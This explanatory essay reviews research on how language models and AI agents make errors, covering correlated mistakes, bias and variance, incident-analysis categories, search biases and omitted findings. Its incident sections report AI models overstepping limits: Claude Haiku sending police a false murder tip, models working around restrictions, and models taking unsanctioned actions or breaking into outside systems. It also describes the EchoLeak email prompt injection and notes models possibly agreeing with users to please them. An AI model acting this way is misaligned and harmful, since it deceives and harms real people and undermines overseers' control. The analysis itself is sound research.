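Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing between two answers.

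The claim that people don't fail in this way is less secure. The researchers gave examples of mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Defining a Shakespearean sonnet is easier than writing one, so a person might also manage the first and fail at the second. Some answers were also matters of judgment, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. The researchers did check whether a definition alone was too easy a test of understanding. When they also required several correct classifications, a model's later answers were only modestly more reliable.

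In another test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves about 30% of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time. But when models wrote, answered and graded new questions related to an exam question, o3-mini had an error rate of about 33%. Reasoning models therefore seem to avoid some of these inconsistencies but not all.

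Human exams can still be useful for testing models. A model that does well on one set of medical exam questions will probably do well on another set like it. But its score is doubtful evidence that it can treat patients as well as a person with the same score.

### Mistakes that models share with one another

Language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors users can catch by asking a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

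Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce agreement. As models improve, correct answers marked wrong may make up a larger share of their remaining "errors". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 difficult questions, and listed flawed questions among the possible reasons.

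Models also give similar answers when no answer is wrong, so bad questions can't be the whole explanation. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and 27 of them chose "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 94% of the time. Models whose answers are this similar may well guess alike on questions they can't answer.

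*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure better suited to such comparisons. If the right answer is C and one model chooses A while another chooses B, error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong, whereas the new measure counts it as disagreement. The new measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

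Shared mistakes matter when one model grades another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

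The same problem could affect job applicants. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have been rejected everywhere. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but those the models misjudged would have gained little by applying elsewhere.

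### Steady and scattered errors

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that a model could answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates such errors from "self-consistent" ones, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 further attempts. For numerical answers, statisticians make a similar distinction with this formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance

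Bias here means the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109, 111, 109, 111 | 110 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

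The errors are almost the same size, but they need different explanations. An anchor, or a habit learned from training text, could explain why the answers in the first row are always too high, but not why those in the second row are too low as often as too high. The process behind the second row is unstable, perhaps because the model assigns two answers almost equal probability and the random choice of tokens determines which one it gives, or because a small slip early in a calculation leads each attempt to a different answer. Averaging many answers would remove most of the error in the second row and almost none in the first.

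Whether an error looks consistent can depend on what the researcher varies. A model that always picks the first option will look biased if the options stay in the same order, but erratic if the researcher shuffles them between attempts. Scattered answers may therefore result from a simple bias.

### Longer tasks and larger models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which it calls error-incoherence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions.

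Harder questions also take longer, so the team compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But when the team allowed the models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself is probably not the main cause of incoherence. A model may write more when it is already having difficulty.

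Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even as a model's answers become less scattered. If bias² falls from 60 to 20 and variance from 40 to 30, total error halves, but variance's share of it grows from 40% to 60%. The team saw something like this in small networks they trained to imitate a simple mathematical procedure, where bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

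Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear right answers, where they believe training rewarded roughly what developers wanted. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often that will happen.

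They also confirmed that averaging reduces scattered errors. When they combined several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, because once it has deleted a file, it usually can't try again.

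## Human-error categories applied to AI agents at work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a web browser. Codex could write a program that deletes the wrong files but couldn't run it, whereas an agent can do both. The agent might have overlooked a file, misread the request or typed the wrong command, so investigators can't tell from the damage alone what to fix, just as they can't when a person causes an accident.

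### Classifying an error by what failed

Suppose a pilot lands with the wheels up. The pilot may have missed the warning light, seen it and assumed it was faulty, decided to land anyway, or pulled the wrong lever. A brighter light would help only in the first case. Investigators therefore ask which mental function failed and then what made the failure likely. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the wider organisation.

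In August 2025, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach to AI. They sort an agent's "cognitive errors" into four categories, and illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a website:

| Category | What the agent fails to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Notice relevant information | Overlooks existing code and plans to write it again |
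| Understanding | Work out what the information means for the task | Doesn't realise that subscribers need repeated billing |
| Decision-making | Weigh the options and choose well | Builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer one |
| Action execution | Carry out the plan properly | Leaves out the code that handles errors |

In James Reason's terms, a slip would be a failure of action execution, and a mistake would usually be one of understanding or decision-making.

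These errors come at the end of a chain of causes. Some earlier causes are system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Others are contextual factors, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal the recipient's private information. The public information is consistent with either an error of understanding, in which Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or an error of decision-making, in which it identified the attacker's instructions as malicious but followed them anyway.

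Investigators need three kinds of information to tell such explanations apart. The first is activity logs, which contain the prompts, the pages the agent read, its reasoning and its actions. The second is documentation of the exact model version and any recent changes to it, along with access to the system so that investigators can rerun the incident. The third is details of the tools, including any errors they produced. Public incident databases rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports, which seldom include any of this. Even complete logs may mislead, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, as with Claude's account of its addition.

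Ezell and colleagues use the categories "without implying a human-like mental state". An observation error, for example, means only that the agent acted as if it lacked information that was available to it. Investigators can use the categories to form hypotheses and then test them, which is the use of the human analogy that assumes the least.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. The model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page described the murder and had a form for witnesses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others.

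Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from the report. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer.

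Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and that it had never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its test logs on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it.

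Ezell and colleagues' categories suggest these possible causes:

| Possible cause | Public facts | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the model missed signs that the form went to real police | The tip used the street name, so the model had read part of the page | The page as the model received it |
| Understanding: it took the form for a harmless exercise | None either way | Its reasoning before it sent the tip |
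| Decision-making: it knew the form was real and lied anyway | It could have invented a different task | Its reasoning and any alternatives it considered |
| Action execution: it meant to fill in the form but not send it | The form went through | Its plan and each action it took |
| Context: the instructions left a gap | **Supported:** they did not rule out forms | None needed |
| Context: the tools allowed real harm | **Supported:** the model could submit forms on live websites | None needed |
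| System: training made the model too reluctant to stop | Anthropic says it is changing its training | Training records and tests of other versions |

The facts support the two contextual factors but don't show which cognitive function failed. The failure may have been in decision-making, since the model chose to send a false statement, or in understanding, if the model thought the form was part of an exercise. An execution error is also possible. Fortune describes another case from the same report in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

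Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits the cases in which models got around a fee or a tool limit better than it fits the police tip, because Haiku could choose its own task and none of the public accounts mentions a restriction it worked around.

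According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. The company also says it can't rely on instructions alone, because ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use.

An investigator using the aviation system would also examine supervision. People at Anthropic let an agent act on random live websites, and their monitoring took ten weeks to find the result. Ezell and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for supervision, which may be easier to fix than the model. Their advice on keeping records is relevant, though. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, so if a customer's agent had sent the same tip, the log might have been gone before anyone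 looked for it.

### Finding the stage at which a search goes wrong

Researchers can get complete records by building the agent's environment themselves. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, created 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. An agent had to answer a question by searching for keywords and opening documents. The names and events were invented, so models couldn't answer from memory.

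The November 2026 study tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used a paired design, in which the same model answers the same question in the same world under two conditions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the results.

In the anchoring test, the first page of search results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the two relevant documents changed. Nine models gave the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Fable 5 gave too many empty responses for a reliable result.

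These answers may be reasonable. The agents could make only three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents, so they often had one document on each side. Real search engines try to put better results first, so using the order to break a tie could be sensible. Many agents refused to choose. GLM-5 did so in 89% of trials, so the order could rarely affect its answers.

The logs also show that similar errors arose at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Opus's errors seem to have come from missing information, while MiniMax often failed to use information it had. However, the models chose which documents to open,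 so the trials may also have differed in other ways.

As a control, Xiao and Yu gave the models the full text of all the relevant documents at once, without any searching. Document order had no detectable effect on nine models' answers but shifted Qwen3-Next's by 7.5 points. They suggest that agents are more sensitive to order while searching. But the control gave the models three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, instead of one of each, and this extra evidence may have reduced the effect of order. A fairer control would supply only the two documents from the first page.

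For confirmation bias, the user suggested a wrong answer, added "but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of missing responses. The other six models did worse than when the user suggested nothing. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding opposing evidence | Drop in opening it |
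|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the opposing evidence, and Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it. The other three usually opened it but still answered wrongly. A final score would not have shown these differences.

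The logs show at which stage the models went wrong, but not why. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. A keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it, so Luna may have missed opposing evidence because it searched badly rather than because it tends to avoid such evidence. Correct suggestions also improved accuracy, by 30.5 points in Luna's case. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the models may have trusted the user or tried to please them.

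Knowing the stage at which an agent fails doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened barely more opposing evidence than before. MiniMax did open more, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### When a neutral control has an effect of its own

Xiao and Yu also tested whether a record of fruitless work makes an agent continue an unproductive search. Any long record might distract a model, so they compared ten steps of fruitless searching with ten steps of neutral searching of similar length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive search in 100% of trials with no record, 87% with the neutral record and 23.5% with the fruitless one. Length therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop, and the fruitless work for another 63.5. The neutral record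 made no difference to the other eight models tested. Seven of them switched slightly less often after fruitless work, and MiniMax was unaffected.

This resembles people's reluctance to abandon a failing plan, which some psychologists attribute to feeling responsible for the original decision. If that were the cause in models, the effect should be weaker when the earlier work is someone else's. Describing the same work as another assistant's made no detectable difference, so the experiment does not support this explanation for models.

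In another study, the neutral control changed the models' behaviour more than the biased material did. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight older models on nine of Malberg and colleagues' biases. Each model answered with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed a bias. These are the average sizes of the bias scores for three of the models:

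| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

The neutral message alone raised Llama's bias score by 0.086, and the biased content then lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, a researcher would conclude that the biased message made Llama more biased by 0.051. The neutral message had a larger effect than the biased content in seven of the eight models, and about the same effect in GPT-4o. The scores ignore direction, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model became more like people. But anyone who blames an agent's error on biased content in its context needs to check that neutral text of the same kind doesn't have the same effect.

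### Critical findings that models leave out

An agent can also do what the user asked but fail to mention a danger it could have reported. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes missed someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In a later one, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted in the scan, though many had looked straight at it.

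Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. In June 2026, four models received each case with three different instructions. They reported the dangerous finding at these rates:

| Model | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule and mention nothing else | Report all significant findings |
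|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | About 100% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | About 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | About 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | About 100% |

Larger models weren't always better. On 24 of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger at most 9% of the time under the narrow instructions. GPT-5 never reported it, though only nine pairs of its answers were usable for the detailed analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the instructions explicitly banned safety warnings.

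The comparison with inattentional blindness in humans is weak when the user tells the model to mention nothing else. A model that then omits the collapsed lung is obeying the user, whereas people who counted passes were not told to keep quiet about gorillas. Shin replies that instructions also direct people's attention in the human experiments. They do, but those people often fail to report the gorilla even when asked whether they saw anything unusual. The request for a detailed work-up is a fairer comparison, because it leaves the model free to mention the danger.

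Even there, Shin measured only what models reported. A model that had represented the collapsed lung but omitted it as outside the request would give the same answer as one that had not represented it. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the error could be one of decision-making or observation. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle this, because it could reread the case before answering. A probe of an open model's activations during the narrow task could at least show whether the information was present.

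Another of Shin's experiments is evidence against a close parallel with human error. If concentrating on a demanding task causes the omissions, they should become more common as the task becomes more demanding. But Claude Haiku 4.5 never mentioned the danger when asked one specific question about the nodule, and mentioned it in 88% of cases when asked three. Its answers were also longer with three questions. Shin concludes that the omissions depend on how much the model takes the request to cover, and that the mechanism probably differs from the human one.

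A test with pictures is closer to the original experiments. Models counted ribs in chest images to which Shin had added a yellow star. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. Two of the 12 base images were not X-rays, but excluding them did not change GPT-4o's result.

The omission matters to a hospital whatever its cause, and the remedy may be simple. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to flag any omitted critical finding, checked GPT-4o mini's reports against the original cases. It caught all 24 omissions and raised three false alerts in 24 cases with no hidden danger. The two models might share many errors on other tasks. Here, though, the checker had a broader instruction, and GPT-4o mini could report these dangers when asked to mention everything.

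### Rates and controls in real incidents

Real incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. Someone testing models against a list of human biases would have had little reason to check whether a model would pose as a murder witness. Incidents also show what happens after the error, such as how long a company takes to notice it. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, by contrast, the documents contain about 18 words each, and an error such as naming the wrong director of an imaginary symposium harms nobody.

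A single incident doesn't show how often an error occurs. Public accounts of the police tip don't include how many pages Haiku visited or how many of them had similar forms. One false tip per ten such forms would suggest a far more error-prone model than one per million.

In a UK test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). This rate applies only to similar tests, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

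A large number of logs doesn't guarantee a useful error rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious. A rate of four in 481 million would be misleading because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break in.

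Incidents also lack controls, but investigators with the logs can sometimes add them afterwards. In those four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so its error might have been a misunderstanding. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and ran Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic could test the police tip similarly by rerunning Haiku many times on a copy of the page, with and without a notice that the form goes to real detectives.
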